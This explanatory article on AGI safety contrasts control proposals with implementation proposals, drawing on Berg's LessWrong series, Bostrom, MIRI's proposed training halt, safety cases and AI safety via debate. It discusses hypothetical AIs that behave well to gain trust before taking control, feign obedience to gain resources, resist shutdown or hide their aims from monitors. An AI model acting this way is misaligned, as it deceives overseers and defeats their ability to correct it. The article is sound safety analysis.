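# Control proposals and implementation proposals for AGI

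## What control proposals and implementation proposals are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people in most cognitive work. People who expect AGI to be dangerous have proposed two kinds of plans for making it safe. A control proposal is a plan for what to do to an AGI, its training or its supervision to make a particular bad outcome unlikely. That outcome may be as severe as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. An implementation proposal is a plan for getting the relevant developers to adopt a control proposal and carry it out. For example, AI safety via debate, which trains AI systems by having them argue opposing sides before a human judge, is a control proposal. A law requiring every AI laboratory to train its systems this way would be an implementation proposal.

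The two names come from Berg (2022), in *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, a series of posts on the web forum LessWrong. Berg, then finishing a degree in cognitive science at Yale, wanted to list the questions that any programme of AGI safety research would have to answer. The series received little attention (the post on implementation has a forum score of 6), and other writers had made similar distinctions before him. His contribution was to put the adoption of a safeguard on the same list as its design.

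As a rule of thumb, a plan contains a control proposal if it would change a machine or how somebody trains or watches it. It contains an implementation proposal if it would change the laws, money or opinion that influence a developer's choices. The developer could be a firm, a state, or one programmer working alone, a case that Berg takes seriously.

### Why developers might lose control of an AGI

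Definitions of AGI differ, and the differences affect how alarming the subject looks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a report on what might follow if the US government took over AGI development, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human ability in all cognitive areas. In *Question 1*, Berg uses a much less demanding definition of general intelligence: the ability to achieve goals efficiently in a wide range of domains. By this definition, a bottlenose dolphin has general intelligence, and an AGI could be less intelligent than a person. But he thinks such an AGI might pose very little existential risk and that the danger grows with intelligence, so the stronger definition leaves out little of what worries him.

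Developers would build an AGI to achieve goals, but most goals can be achieved in ways that nobody wanted. Berg's *Question 2* gives several examples. One AGI has the goal of ending suffering and does so by killing everyone. Another has the goal of raising living standards in poor countries and raises income per head by making a few people there enormously rich. A third has the same goal as the second and enacts good economic policies, as its developers hoped, but does so because people will then trust it and it can later take control of humanity. People who judged the third AGI by its behaviour would see nothing wrong until it was too late.

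Berg calls a system outer misaligned if it achieves its goal in the wrong way and inner misaligned if it does so for the wrong reason. Most of the literature uses the terms slightly differently. Outer alignment usually concerns whether people would want a system to pursue the objective used in training, and inner alignment concerns whether training produces a system that pursues that objective rather than another. Both sets of definitions classify the examples above in the same way. They differ when the training objective is fine but the system learns a distorted version of it and behaves badly as a result. This is usually called an inner alignment failure, but the system is outer misaligned in Berg's sense because it behaves badly. The usual definitions are more helpful for designing a remedy because they distinguish a fault in the objective from a fault in what the system learned from it.

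A perfectly obedient AGI could still do great harm if its owner asked for a bioweapon. Berg calls this human misalignment, and he thinks it depends less than any other risk on how the AGI works. To avoid it, the owner must have a safer goal available, be able to work out which goals are safer, and be willing to choose one of them even when a more dangerous goal offers more money or power.

Some people doubt that AGI would be hard to control. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who regards control as ordinary engineering: if an AI makes decisions that people dislike, they will change its algorithms. Berg argues against such views in *Question 5*, saying that AGI is unlikely to be harmless by default because it would have to pose no existential risk while achieving any goal that anyone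 might give it. That standard is unreasonably high, since someone can think AGI will probably turn out fine without thinking it safe under every conceivable instruction. Kelly's position has a different weakness, which is that it relies on somebody noticing the fault in time and on the system not obstructing the repair. If an AGI behaved well in order to win trust, nobody would notice the fault.

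### Berg's five questions

Berg's framework consists of five questions, which he puts in this order:

1. What learning architecture will AGI probably have?
2. What bad outcomes are most likely to come from that architecture?
3. What control proposals would make those outcomes less likely?
4. What implementation proposals would get those control proposals used?
5. When will AGI probably be developed?

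He begins with architecture because he holds that controlling a thing generally requires understanding how it works, and an AGI's way of learning is how it becomes able to solve problems it couldn't solve before. AGI did not exist when he wrote, so a control proposal had to rest on a prediction of what it would be like. *Question 1* breaks the prediction into three parts: the basic learning algorithm, how much the system keeps learning after release, and how intelligent it is. In discussing the learning algorithm, he contrasts supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its actions. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters next, as when turning left in a maze changes the choice it faces at the next junction, whereas a supervised system that reads a handwritten digit as a 7 does not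 thereby affect which digit it sees next.

This part of the framework has aged least well. A commenter on the post objects that supervised and reinforcement learning are different problems or types of system, whereas an architecture is something like a deep neural network, which can be used for either. Large language models blur the contrast further because, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes, developers train them to predict text and may then fine-tune them by reinforcement learning from human feedback. We would learn little about such a system from a forecast that picks one of Berg's two algorithms.

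The question of whether an AGI keeps learning after release best shows how each answer affects the next. If a researcher predicts that the AGI will stop learning once its developers release it, the bad outcomes to worry about are those that one finished system might cause, and a control proposal has to make that system safe. If the AGI keeps learning, then according to *Question 2* the proposal has to cover a vast number of states that the system might grow into, and someone has to think about them before release. *Question 2* compares the first task to engineering and the second to raising a child. The implementation proposal seems to change too. Testing before release might be enough for a system that has stopped learning, but the developer of a system that keeps learning would probably have to keep paying for supervision for as long as the system ran, and somebody would have to give that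 developer a reason to do so.

The questions depend on one another less than their numbering suggests. Berg thinks misalignment could arise in an AGI of any architecture, so a researcher can study it without having answered the opening question. He replies that a risk common to two architectures may still need a different remedy in each. That is plausible, but he gives no example, and his guesses about which architecture favours which kind of misalignment are openly tentative. Later questions can also affect earlier ones. If developers refuse to use a safeguard because it costs too much, its designers have a reason to develop a cheaper one.

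The date of AGI does not belong to the chain. Its role is to set a deadline for the other four answers, and *Question 5* contains a procedure for estimating it from three guesses: how many major breakthroughs still lie between the present and AGI, how long the next one will take, and whether each breakthrough hastens the one after it, delays it or makes no difference. The worked example concerns a man called Bob who expects two more breakthroughs. Three gaps therefore separate him from AGI, the last of them running from the second breakthrough to AGI itself. Bob thinks that the first gap will last at most three years and that each gap will be shorter than the one before by some amount ε. His upper bound is then

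3 + (3 − ε) + (3 − 2ε) = 9 − 3ε years.

Bob's central estimate is supposed to be about six years. The formula gives six if ε is one year, and nothing else in the example determines the figure.

A commenter under the post raised a more serious problem. Suppose discoveries arrive at times 1, 3/2, 11/6 and 25/12, so that the gaps between them shrink from 1/2 to 1/3 to 1/4, and suppose they add 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a unit of knowledge. Someone counting breakthroughs would see acceleration, but the knowledge gained per unit of time is falling, and the total never reaches two units however long the series runs. Berg answered that an eighth of a unit would hardly count as a breakthrough. The commenter replied that a forecaster who ignores the small advances also ignores the evidence that progress is slowing, which seems right. The method needs breakthroughs of roughly equal size, and there is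 no obvious way to check that they are.

Berg suggests that researchers put their answers to all five questions at the top of their technical papers. He gives an example but warns that the views in it are not his own. Its imaginary author expects an AGI of about human level that learns mostly by supervised learning, with some reinforcement learning, and keeps learning a little after release. She worries about inner misalignment and about instrumental convergence, which is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same intermediate things, such as resources or protection against being switched off. She is interested in two control proposals, one to train a model to imitate a person who has the model's own help and the other to give AGI something like human social cognition. On implementation, she wants safeguards to be as painless as possible for developers, so that they need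 little outside pressure to adopt them. She expects AGI in about twenty years, with three breakthroughs still to come at a steady pace, which by Bob's way of counting makes four gaps of five years each. She used to be undecided about architecture but has become far more confident in supervised learning.

A statement like this would be useful even to someone who rejects the framework behind it. When two researchers disagree about a control proposal, readers now often have to guess whether they disagree about the proposal itself or about the AGI it is for.

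### The senses of "implementation" and "control"

To a software engineer, implementing a design means building it. An engineer who writes the code for a debate between two models has implemented debate, even if her employer never uses the code. To a policy-maker, implementing a measure means getting it adopted, which is the main purpose of an implementation proposal. The word can also mean carrying out a measure faithfully. If a laboratory announces that it will train its systems by debate but gives its judges two minutes per debate instead of the hour the proposal called for, it has adopted the proposal but implemented it badly. Fidelity is a clearer word for how closely a developer's practice matches what the control proposal specifies.

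"Implementation" is sometimes used in the engineer's sense where a reader might expect the policy-maker's. Hubinger and colleagues use "implementation competitiveness" to mean how difficult a training plan is to execute compared with the alternatives. A plan could score very well on that measure even if nobody had considered how a laboratory would come to choose it. Ease of execution is one reason a laboratory might choose a plan, but it is a property of the control proposal.

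"Control" has a broad sense and a narrow one. Berg uses the older, broad sense, which covers any change to an AGI, its training or its supervision that makes the bad outcome less likely, including changes that give the system better goals in the first place. He also includes changes that affect the people who assign the goals. If a human supervisor has only a vague idea of what she wants from an AGI, a tool that helps her state it precisely is a control proposal on his account. A plan for getting laboratories to give their supervisors the tool would be an implementation proposal. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* uses "control" in the narrow sense, for a newer research programme on safeguards meant to hold even if the model is misaligned.

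### Earlier versions of the distinction

Bostrom split the problem in two in 2014. According to the chapter summary in *Superintelligence 13*, the sponsor of an AI project wants its developers to do what the sponsor wishes, which is the principal-agent problem that any employer has with employees. The developers in turn want the AI to do what they wish, which is a new problem. Observing the AI's behaviour will not solve this second problem, so Bostrom describes two families of methods. Capability control limits what the AI can do. For instance, boxing minimises its contact with the outside world, and a tripwire is a test, hidden from the AI, that shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants.

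All of these are control proposals, so the problem between developer and AI matches that side of Berg's distinction well. The problem between sponsor and developer matches implementation proposals much less well. A sponsor already has power over its developers because it pays them and can dismiss them, whereas an implementation proposal has to reach developers who have no sponsor in common and may be competing with one another. A political scientist who joined the reading group's discussion complained about this gap. Too many of the comments, the political scientist wrote, discussed what "we" should do about AI, when politics always includes a "them": rival states, and rival agencies within one state, each with its own secrets and some more careful than others.

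Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy came closer to the later distinction in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a survey of proposals. They sort the proposals into societal proposals, external constraints on what an AGI can do, and internal designs that make the AGI itself safe. External constraints, such as a sealed computer, and internal designs, such as a system built to share its makers' values, are both control proposals. Regulation of AI research is a societal proposal, and it can serve as an implementation proposal if the rules require a particular safeguard. But the societal class also includes giving up AGI altogether and doing nothing, neither of which gets a safeguard used.

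### Sorting real proposals

Some proposals are clearly control proposals. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger and his co-authors, proposes that developers treat a large language model as a predictor of the world and choose its inputs with care. For example, given a record of a researcher starting a project, the model might predict what she will have written a year later. But it may instead predict the output of a malign AI, and much of the paper is about how to prevent that. A developer could follow the advice by changing only the prompt, though the paper also counts fine-tuning. Either way, it is a control proposal because it concerns how people use the machine. Berg discusses another clear example, an international law against operating an AGI that lacks the proper safeguards, and considers it necessary but insufficient. The law is a control proposal because it leaves the safeguards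 for others to specify.

The philosopher Toby Ord's case for a moratorium is harder to classify. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he prefers a moratorium to a pause because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, whereas under a moratorium society would have to find a compelling case for lifting the ban. He has not settled on the limit, which might be a ceiling on capabilities, a cap on how fast they grow each year, or a cap on the computing power that goes into using AI for AI research. The ban would apply to developers, which puts it nearer to implementation, but they would have to hold back rather than add anything to an AGI. A capability ceiling would also resemble what Bostrom calls stunting, a form of capability control, so a moratorium of that kind could fairly be called mixed.

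| Proposal | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety via debate | Control | It changes how developers train a system and how a human judge assesses its answers. |
| Boxing, as in *Superintelligence 13* | Control | It restricts the AI's contact with the outside world. |
| Careful conditioning of predictive models, from Hubinger and colleagues | Control | It governs what people ask a model to predict. |
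| A law against operating AGI without safeguards, which Berg discusses | Implementation | It puts pressure on developers to use safeguards that others have designed. |
| A moratorium, as in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* | Implementation, loosely | It binds developers but gives them no safeguard to adopt. |
| A government-run AGI project, as in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Mixed | It pairs seven safety features with direct state control over the developer that would have to use them. |

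## Why both kinds of proposal are needed

Berg imagines a case in which researchers have correctly predicted how AGI will learn, foreseen the dangers, and designed control proposals that provably deal with them. He thinks this would still not be enough unless somebody also had a plan for getting the proposals used.

### The argument in steps

Berg's reasoning has four steps:

1. AGI safety research aims to make existential catastrophes caused by AGI less likely.
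2. A control proposal makes them less likely only if it is running on the systems that could cause them.
3. The people who build those systems may not use it of their own accord.
4. A research agenda that has no plan for adoption is therefore incomplete.

The second step is almost self-evident. If AI safety via debate works perfectly but one laboratory trains its AGI some other way, debate does not make that laboratory's AGI safer.

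The argument depends mostly on the third step, because the first two show that adoption has to happen but not that anybody has to plan for it. A training method that made AI systems both safer and more capable might spread through the industry without a law or a campaign. Berg expects more trouble because, as the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes describes them, the people who would have to cooperate are many thousands of skilled researchers around the world who disagree about practically everything, have nobody overseeing them, and in some cases work in secret military laboratories. So they are unlikely to all adopt a safeguard unprompted, particularly one that required some sacrifice.

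Implementation proposals also depend on control proposals. Suppose every major government required AGI developers to use proper safeguards, but nobody had designed one that worked. Developers could comply fully with the law and still lose control of their systems. Berg spends little time on this half of the case, presumably because few of his readers would have doubted it.

### The arithmetic of effectiveness and adoption

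An illustration with made-up numbers shows how the two kinds of proposal combine. Suppose that five developers are each about to build an AGI, and that each will adopt a certain control proposal with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The proposal's effectiveness if used is also 0.9, so there is a 90% chance that it prevents disaster when everyone carries it out as specified. Finally, suppose that a single unsafeguarded system is enough to cause disaster. The world is then safe only if all five developers adopt the proposal and the proposal works:

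0.9 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.53.

A good safeguard that each developer will very probably adopt gives only slightly better than even odds of safety. If researchers improve its effectiveness to 0.99, the chance of safety rises to about 0.58, and even a flawless design would raise it only to 0.59. If the probability that each developer adopts the safeguard rises to 0.99 instead, the chance of safety is about 0.86.

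The size of the gap comes from the assumptions, so it doesn't show that adoption generally matters more than design. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately.

| Assumptions | Chance of safety | With effectiveness at 0.99 | With adoption at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| All five developers adopt together or not at all | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Disaster takes two unsafeguarded systems | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
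| The proposal works or fails separately for each developer | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Developers might adopt the control proposal together if one enforceable law bound them all. Adoption would then be a single event instead of five, and improving it would do exactly as much good as improving the design. If the world could survive one unsafeguarded system but not two, improving the design would do very slightly more good. The last row concerns the original formula's assumption that the control proposal works for everyone or for no one. This makes sense if the proposal would fail through a flaw in its design. If it would fail through bad luck or a mistake at a particular laboratory, each developer runs that risk separately, and the advantage of improving adoption disappears.

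In every row, the chance of safety is zero if either effectiveness or adoption is zero, so both kinds of proposal are needed. This assumes that an AGI without safeguards always causes disaster. Someone who shares Kevin Kelly's view that control is ordinary engineering would put the chance of disaster far lower, and would not expect zero adoption to rule out safety.

Two papers give reasons to think that one system could be enough to do serious damage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, hold that anyone who built artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would threaten everyone on Earth. On deliberate misuse, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, point out that if one developer blocks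 dangerous uses of its system and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. That works only if the less secure system is capable enough for the attack, so the formula should count only developers whose systems could do serious damage. With two such developers, the original assumptions give 0.73, and with ten they give 0.31.

The formula also treats effectiveness and adoption as separate numbers, but changing one will often change the other. According to Berg, the more a control proposal constrains developers, the more pressure it takes to get them to adopt it, whereas a painless proposal needs little pressure but is probably harder to design and guarantee. Suppose a stricter form of debate raises effectiveness from 0.9 to 0.99, but its expense lowers each developer's probability of adopting it from 0.9 to 0.85. The chance of safety then falls from 0.53 to 0.44. Under the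 original assumptions, a drop in adoption to 0.88 is enough to cancel the benefit of the better design.

The two can also rise together, because strong evidence that a safeguard works gives a regulator or a company's board a better reason to insist on it. A laboratory that sees a rival skip a costly safeguard also has more reason to skip it, so developers' decisions about adoption probably aren't independent, as the original example assumes they are.

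### Leaving adoption to governance specialists

Berg anticipates that a safety researcher could accept all of this and still object that their goal is to find technical solutions, and that people who work on AI governance can handle adoption. He is sympathetic to this objection but doesn't think it is quite right.

The objection is partly right. The four steps show that the field as a whole needs a plan for adoption, but not that the people who design control proposals should write it. Berg treats the first claim as if it implied the second when he says that safety researchers must put serious effort into implementation, though he allows that they may need to bring in others.

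He has a better reply, which draws on an analogy with climate change. He argues that getting a firm like Amazon to become carbon neutral means finding methods that cost it as little as possible, then applying enough financial, social and political pressure to make it accept the remaining cost. Campaigners and legislators can apply the pressure, but engineers have to find the cheap methods. If climate scientists had invented a device that fitted onto any smokestack and made greenhouse gases harmless, firms would have needed much less persuading than they do when they have to rethink how they use energy.

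AGI safety researchers are in the same position as the inventors of that device. The designers of a control proposal largely determine whether it slows training or requires thousands of hours of human judging, and a governance specialist can do little about this once the proposal is finished. So the designers have to think about adoption even if they never speak to a politician. Evan Hubinger and others use the term "competitiveness" for how well a proposal avoids such burdens.

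Berg's case for involving researchers in implementation is weaker. He wants them to help make experts and the public more aware of the risks of AGI, but admits that this takes quite different skills from designing control proposals. People who already have those skills would probably do it better, though they would still need to know what they were asking for. Researchers also can't hand a problem over to specialists they have no contact with, and a commenter on Berg's forum post noted that although there is a lot of AI policy research, the people who do it rarely post there.

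Google DeepMind has adopted a division of labour much like the one in the objection. In a 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues set out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from AGI, but cover only technical measures. They describe this as only half of the picture and call governance "equally if not more important". They leave it out mainly because the paper concerns what Google DeepMind itself should do, whereas governance needs wider engagement from society. They write that if a careless developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish much.

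The paper covers misuse, in which a user sets out to do harm, and misalignment, in which the AI knowingly does something that its developer didn't intend. It leaves out structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and which nobody could have prevented by fixing one system. Shah and colleagues say that these often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer is poorly placed to supply. The paper therefore roughly separates what one company can do to its own systems from what several parties would have to agree on. This is close to the distinction between control and implementation proposals, except that a plan to get a single company to use its own safeguards would also be an implementation proposal.

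A company that leaves governance to others can still choose technical safeguards that other developers are more likely to adopt. Shah and colleagues think AGI by 2030 is plausible, so they favour safeguards that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. They also hope the paper will help build consensus on standards, which would discourage competitors from cutting corners.

### Wentworth's objection

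John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a more radical objection in a comment on the post introducing the five questions, saying that none of them has to be answered to minimise existential risk from AI. He had earlier described AGI safety as preparadigmatic, meaning that it lacked an agreed set of questions and methods, and Berg wrote his series partly in response to that description.

He hopes for a theory of alignment that resembles thermodynamics, which sets limits on every heat engine, whatever its design. Such a theory would make it unnecessary to predict the architecture of AGI. It would also survive changes in technology, which he thinks make architecture-specific work obsolete roughly every five years. He also objects to starting from a list of likely failures. He would take the shortest path to aligned AI whether AGI arrived early or late. He thinks the possibility of a short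 deadline almost never justifies a desperate gamble, because the chance that the gamble pays off has to be multiplied by the chance that AGI is that close.

Berg answered the point about architecture by comparing it to dog training. Some methods work on every breed, but Afghan hounds are reportedly much harder to train than golden retrievers and may need something extra. Wentworth guessed that they just need more of the same training, but said it didn't matter much who was right about dogs. He argued that because Berg had claimed the questions were necessary, Berg had to show that AGI could not become safe without answers to them. On timing, Berg agreed about desperate gambles but thought that there were many possible deadlines between no time and unlimited time, and that the best plan could depend on the deadline.

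Wentworth was most willing to concede points about implementation. He accepted that somebody would eventually have to implement something, but he expected this to be relatively easy "once we have any clue at all what to implement". He therefore thought researchers might be able to minimize the risk without thinking much about implementation beforehand. Berg disagreed completely. He said the difficulty would depend on how competitive the proposals were and on the incentives of whoever controlled the AGI, and he referred Wentworth to his forthcoming post on implementation.

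Wentworth and Berg probably mean different things by "implementation". Wentworth says that researchers could put off thinking about implementation, especially if the core mathematics turned out to be tractable, but he would not recommend it because theory built without empirical feedback is rarely useful. Both remarks make sense if he means turning theory into working software. Berg means getting others, such as a rival company or a foreign government, to choose to use the system. Wentworth could therefore be right that good theory would be easy to turn into code, even if Berg is right that it would be hard to get everyone to run it.

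Wentworth's complaint about necessity applies to either sense of the word, so clarifying the word doesn't resolve it. He proposed that a question isn't necessary if AGI could stop being a serious threat without anyone needing to answer it. Berg accepted this definition, and by that standard a plan for adoption isn't strictly necessary. If a control proposal were, like the smokestack device, so painless that developers had no reason to refuse it, then by Berg's own account safety researchers could skip the public campaigns and political pressure.

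Berg defended a weaker claim in the exchange than he had made in the post. In the post, he wrote that a research agenda would have to answer the five questions correctly to succeed. When pressed, he said that the chance of success was close to zero if researchers failed to think about the questions. He called this basically a tautology, since nobody can plan to avoid bad outcomes from AGI without thinking about AGI, the outcomes and how to avoid them. That may be so, but a tautology can't establish that researchers should forecast the architecture first. Wentworth replied that Berg still hadn't justified the claim of necessity.

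A researcher who hopes that her control proposal will spread by itself still has to consider implementation. She is making a prediction about the proposal's cost and the motives of the people who would use it. To check this prediction, she has to study both, which is already work on implementation. If she learns that she was wrong only after AGI has arrived, there may be no time to start again.

### Restraint instead of a control proposal

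Wentworth suggested testing whether a question is necessary by looking for approaches that get around it. An obvious way to get around the need for control proposals is for every developer to refrain from building AGI.

At the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented a detailed plan for the United States and China to lead a coalition of states that would halt progress towards ASI, possibly for decades. The halt is meant to begin before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. The coalition would prohibit any training run that used more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. For comparison, Scher and colleagues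 estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Instead of a safeguard for AGI, the plan needs a way to detect and stop anyone building it. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing AI chips, and the coalition would track new ones as factories produced them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have physical access to the chips. The coalition would respond to states that broke the rules or stayed outside the agreement with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could escalate to disrupting their work in other ways.

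The plan also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues dislike but consider unavoidable. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After a little over four years at that rate, a training run of 10²² FLOP, small enough to escape monitoring, could achieve what had previously taken 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, may alone have been worth about two years of progress. If algorithms kept improving for long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor those.

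Whether restraint works therefore depends entirely on adoption. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, so they include an implementation proposal, a demanding staged path towards the agreement that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

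The agreement is also supposed to end, though Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open. Their suggestions include a years-long record of success in alignment research, an established consensus that its methods work on ASI, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. The first two amount to a control proposal that experts have good reason to trust. The halt would give researchers more time to find such a proposal, but they would still need one.

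States might also leave before the conditions were met. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how comparable treaties end, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. For a limit on AI training, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded when the agreement starts would specify when development can safely resume. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

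Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and members would want to be free to stay ahead by the time the new one opened. That is a sensible reason for a short notice period, but it would let a major power lawfully return to unrestricted development within a few months of an alarming discovery. Nobody could count on designing and testing a control proposal in that time, so one would have to be ready beforehand, along with a plan to get the departing state to use it.

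Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected somebody was secretly building ASI might have to weigh that risk against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If they chose to build it, the outcome would depend on what safety researchers had achieved during the halt.

A permanent ban, if it held, would be an exception to the claim that both kinds of proposal are necessary, because nobody would need a control proposal for the forbidden systems. Finke notes that some people want humanity never to develop AI beyond certain levels, in which case an agreement would need no conditions for relaxing its limits. Such a ban would also mean giving up whatever good those systems could have done, and enforcing it indefinitely against every state, company and individual able to break it.

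## Specifying a control proposal

"AI safety via debate" is the name of a family of training methods. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, picks out one version for analysis and warns that the people who devised debate might describe it differently. So before anyone can judge whether debate would prevent a catastrophe, someone has to say which version of debate and which catastrophe. A full specification of a control proposal contains seven things:

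1. The kind of system it is for, including whether the system keeps learning after release.
2. The bad outcome that it should make unlikely.
3. What developers do, and whether they do it during training, before release or while the system is in use.
4. Why this should make the bad outcome unlikely.
5. The assumptions on which that explanation depends.
6. The range of capability over which the proposal should work.
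7. The evidence that would show that it doesn't work.

Short descriptions of control proposals often give the procedure and why it might work, but leave out the assumptions, the range of AI capabilities the proposal is meant to cover, and the evidence that would count against it. The capability range matters because a safeguard can stop working as systems improve. For example, an inspector who can follow a weak model's reasoning may be unable to follow a stronger model's. And if no possible evidence would count against a proposal, we learn very little when it succeeds in a test.

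### Training stories

Hubinger later proposed a format for such explanations, which he called a training story. A developer describes the model she expects to have at the end of training (the training goal) and explains why she expects to get that model rather than another (the training rationale). The goal and the rationale each have two parts, shown here for a model that recognises pictures of cats.

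| Part | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: specification | How the desired model works internally | It recognises cats by the visual cues that people use. |
| Goal: desirability | Why any model of that description would be safe and useful | Such cues identify cats well and involve no plans or goals of the model's own. |
| Rationale: constraints | What the training setup requires of the model, and why the desired model qualifies | It must label the training pictures correctly and fit into the chosen neural network. |
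| Rationale: nudges | Why training would favour the desired model over others that also qualify | Human-like cues are the simplest way to label the pictures correctly. |

The constraints alone can't establish that the model is safe. A model that valued classifying cats for its own sake, and planned how to do more of it, could label the training pictures equally well. The developer therefore needs to use the nudges to explain why training wouldn't produce that model.

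Later evidence showed that the training story in this example was partly wrong, since image classifiers often rely on different cues from the ones people use. That hardly matters for a cat classifier, but a similar mistake about an AGI might matter. Hubinger wants developers to work out in advance how far they would miss the training goal if their rationale were slightly wrong, and whether the result would be harmless or catastrophic.

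Desirability is demanding because it must hold for every model that fits the description. A narrower description makes safety easier to defend, but the developer then has to explain why training would produce one of the few models that fit. Hubinger thinks this is easier if the training process naturally favours the goal, if the goal corresponds to features that people know how to look for in a model, and if they can check it piece by piece.

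### Two underspecified proposals

In 2022, a participant in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, used the format to re-examine several proposals from Hubinger's overview. One of them combines reinforcement learning with transparency tools. Developers train an agent in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and corrigibility (accepting correction), hoping to reproduce the evolutionary pressures that made humans cooperative. People then inspect the trained model for deception and other dangerous behaviour, using tools that partly reveal its internal workings.

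The participant concluded that this proposal had no adequate training goal. It describes how the agent should behave, but not an internal algorithm that would keep it cooperative in new situations. It also has no nudges to favour such an algorithm over alternatives that produce the same behaviour in training. Hubinger had already described one alternative, an agent that follows human instructions only because it believes this will help it get more resources. He also worried that agents might learn to cooperate with each other without being very cooperative with people.

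Under the STEM AI proposal, developers restrict a system's subject matter to science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which makes the system less likely to learn about people it could deceive. The participant thought the restriction would help a little but wouldn't be enough by itself, and again found the training goal underspecified.

The participant admitted to being inexperienced, and Hubinger had not checked the results. Still, the verdict on reinforcement learning is easy to confirm from Hubinger's description, which fits both the sincere agent and the resource-seeking one. The verdict doesn't mean that either proposal would fail. As the participant said, rewarding cooperation might help. But nobody can tell whether training has produced the intended model until somebody describes that model.

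The participant also applied the format to a proposal called imitative amplification with intermittent oversight, which fared better. In this proposal, a model learns to imitate a person assisted by the model, and that assisted person periodically checks whether the model is safe enough to continue training. The participant could write down a tentative goal, a model that accurately answers whether models like itself are safe to run. The participant also identified the main obstacle, which was that nobody had transparency tools good enough for the checks.

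### Safety cases

Hubinger's format covers what developers do before a model can affect the world. It therefore leaves out boxing, monitoring and retraining during use, which are all control proposals in Berg's broad sense. It also excludes plans that rely on testing a model's behaviour without explaining how the model works inside.

Safety cases cover more than control. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer could argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that other measures would prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of causing one. The term predates its use for AI. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence, which requires evidence for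 the argument and limits it to a stated setting.

Buhl and colleagues write their safety case in a notation called "claims, arguments, evidence". A safety case in this notation starts with a claim about the whole system, such as that it won't cause unacceptable outcomes, and breaks it into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. If the smaller claims don't logically imply the larger one, the case must include a side-claim that they are sufficient. It also lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains what has been done about each. The format thus has a fixed place for assumptions and refuting evidence.

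A safety case sketch sets out the argument before the evidence exists. Buhl and colleagues leave some of the evidence blank and use the gaps to decide what research to do next.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted the safety case. In industries where accidents kill people, engineers use safety cases to think about hazards throughout a system's life. Alignment researchers, according to the paper, have mostly written them after development, to justify deploying a system. This is a serious objection to safety cases that defend a finished product. It applies less to the debate sketch, which Buhl and colleagues wrote before anyone could build the system in question and which has already influenced the UK AI Security Institute's research plans.

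### Debate as a procedure

Hubinger specifies debate in three steps:

1. Two copies of one model, Alice and Bob, debate each other before a human judge, and developers train the model to win.
2. Each debater can cross-examine earlier versions of the other. Bob might question Alice as she was two moves before, and the judge sees her answers.
3. Each debater can use transparency tools on the other, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking.

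Alice speaks first and may defend any position, so training teaches her to choose the one most likely to win. If honest and helpful answers are the easiest to defend, she will choose them, and after training people can ask her a question and use her opening position as the answer. Cross-examination makes it harder for a debater to change its position during the debate. The transparency tools address the danger that a model might argue well while hiding its own aims.

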